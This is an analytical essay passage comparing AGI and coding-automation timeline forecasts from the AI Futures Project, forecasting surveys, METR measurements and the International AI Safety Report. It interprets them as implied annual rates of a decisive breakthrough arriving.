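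The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot as its assumptions changed. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows a similar pattern among other forecasters, most of whom pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in early 2026.

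The November forecast followed METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made errors. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and notes that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates by a lot. He reports that Christiano, who has long argued for continuous progress, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

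None of these forecasts gives breakthroughs a separate probability. The AI Futures model extends past efficiency gains, including those from the transformer and reasoning models, which amounts to assuming that new ideas will keep arriving at about the same pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead adjust for "unknown unknowns" by moving their coding forecasts later. This makes sense for obstacles that a model omits, and Lifland thinks a similar adjustment served him well before. But an unforeseen breakthrough could also bring the date forward, which the adjustment doesn't account for.

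The Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts ask people for dates and let each person decide what might cause them. The answers can still be compared with the arrival-rate model. The institute's 80 per cent, roughly combined with its conditional dates, gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These correspond to constant rates of 1.7, 2.1 and 2.3 per cent a year respectively. The first AI Impacts forecast in the table corresponds to 2.6 per cent a year up to 2027 and 2.9 per cent up to 2047. Both groups' answers look almost as if people were waiting for one idea that could come in any year, though probably few of them reasoned that way.

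Halstead's forecast for coding, by contrast, implies a rate that falls from about 27 per cent a year until 2030 to 14 per cent a year over the next five years. This makes sense for someone who thinks that current methods will probably succeed soon, and that failure by 2030 would suggest something is missing.

The institute's panel may be too slow to follow trends. In April 2026 its experts expected that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long 80 per cent of the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. If the length doubled just once a year from the May figure, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027.

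The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, is more cautious. Its 2025 edition judged that sudden, broad gains from new algorithms are rare but cannot be ruled out. The 2026 edition considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. For a planner, "rare" covers a wide range. If a decisive idea has a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the median wait is 139 years, but at 5 per cent it is 14 years.
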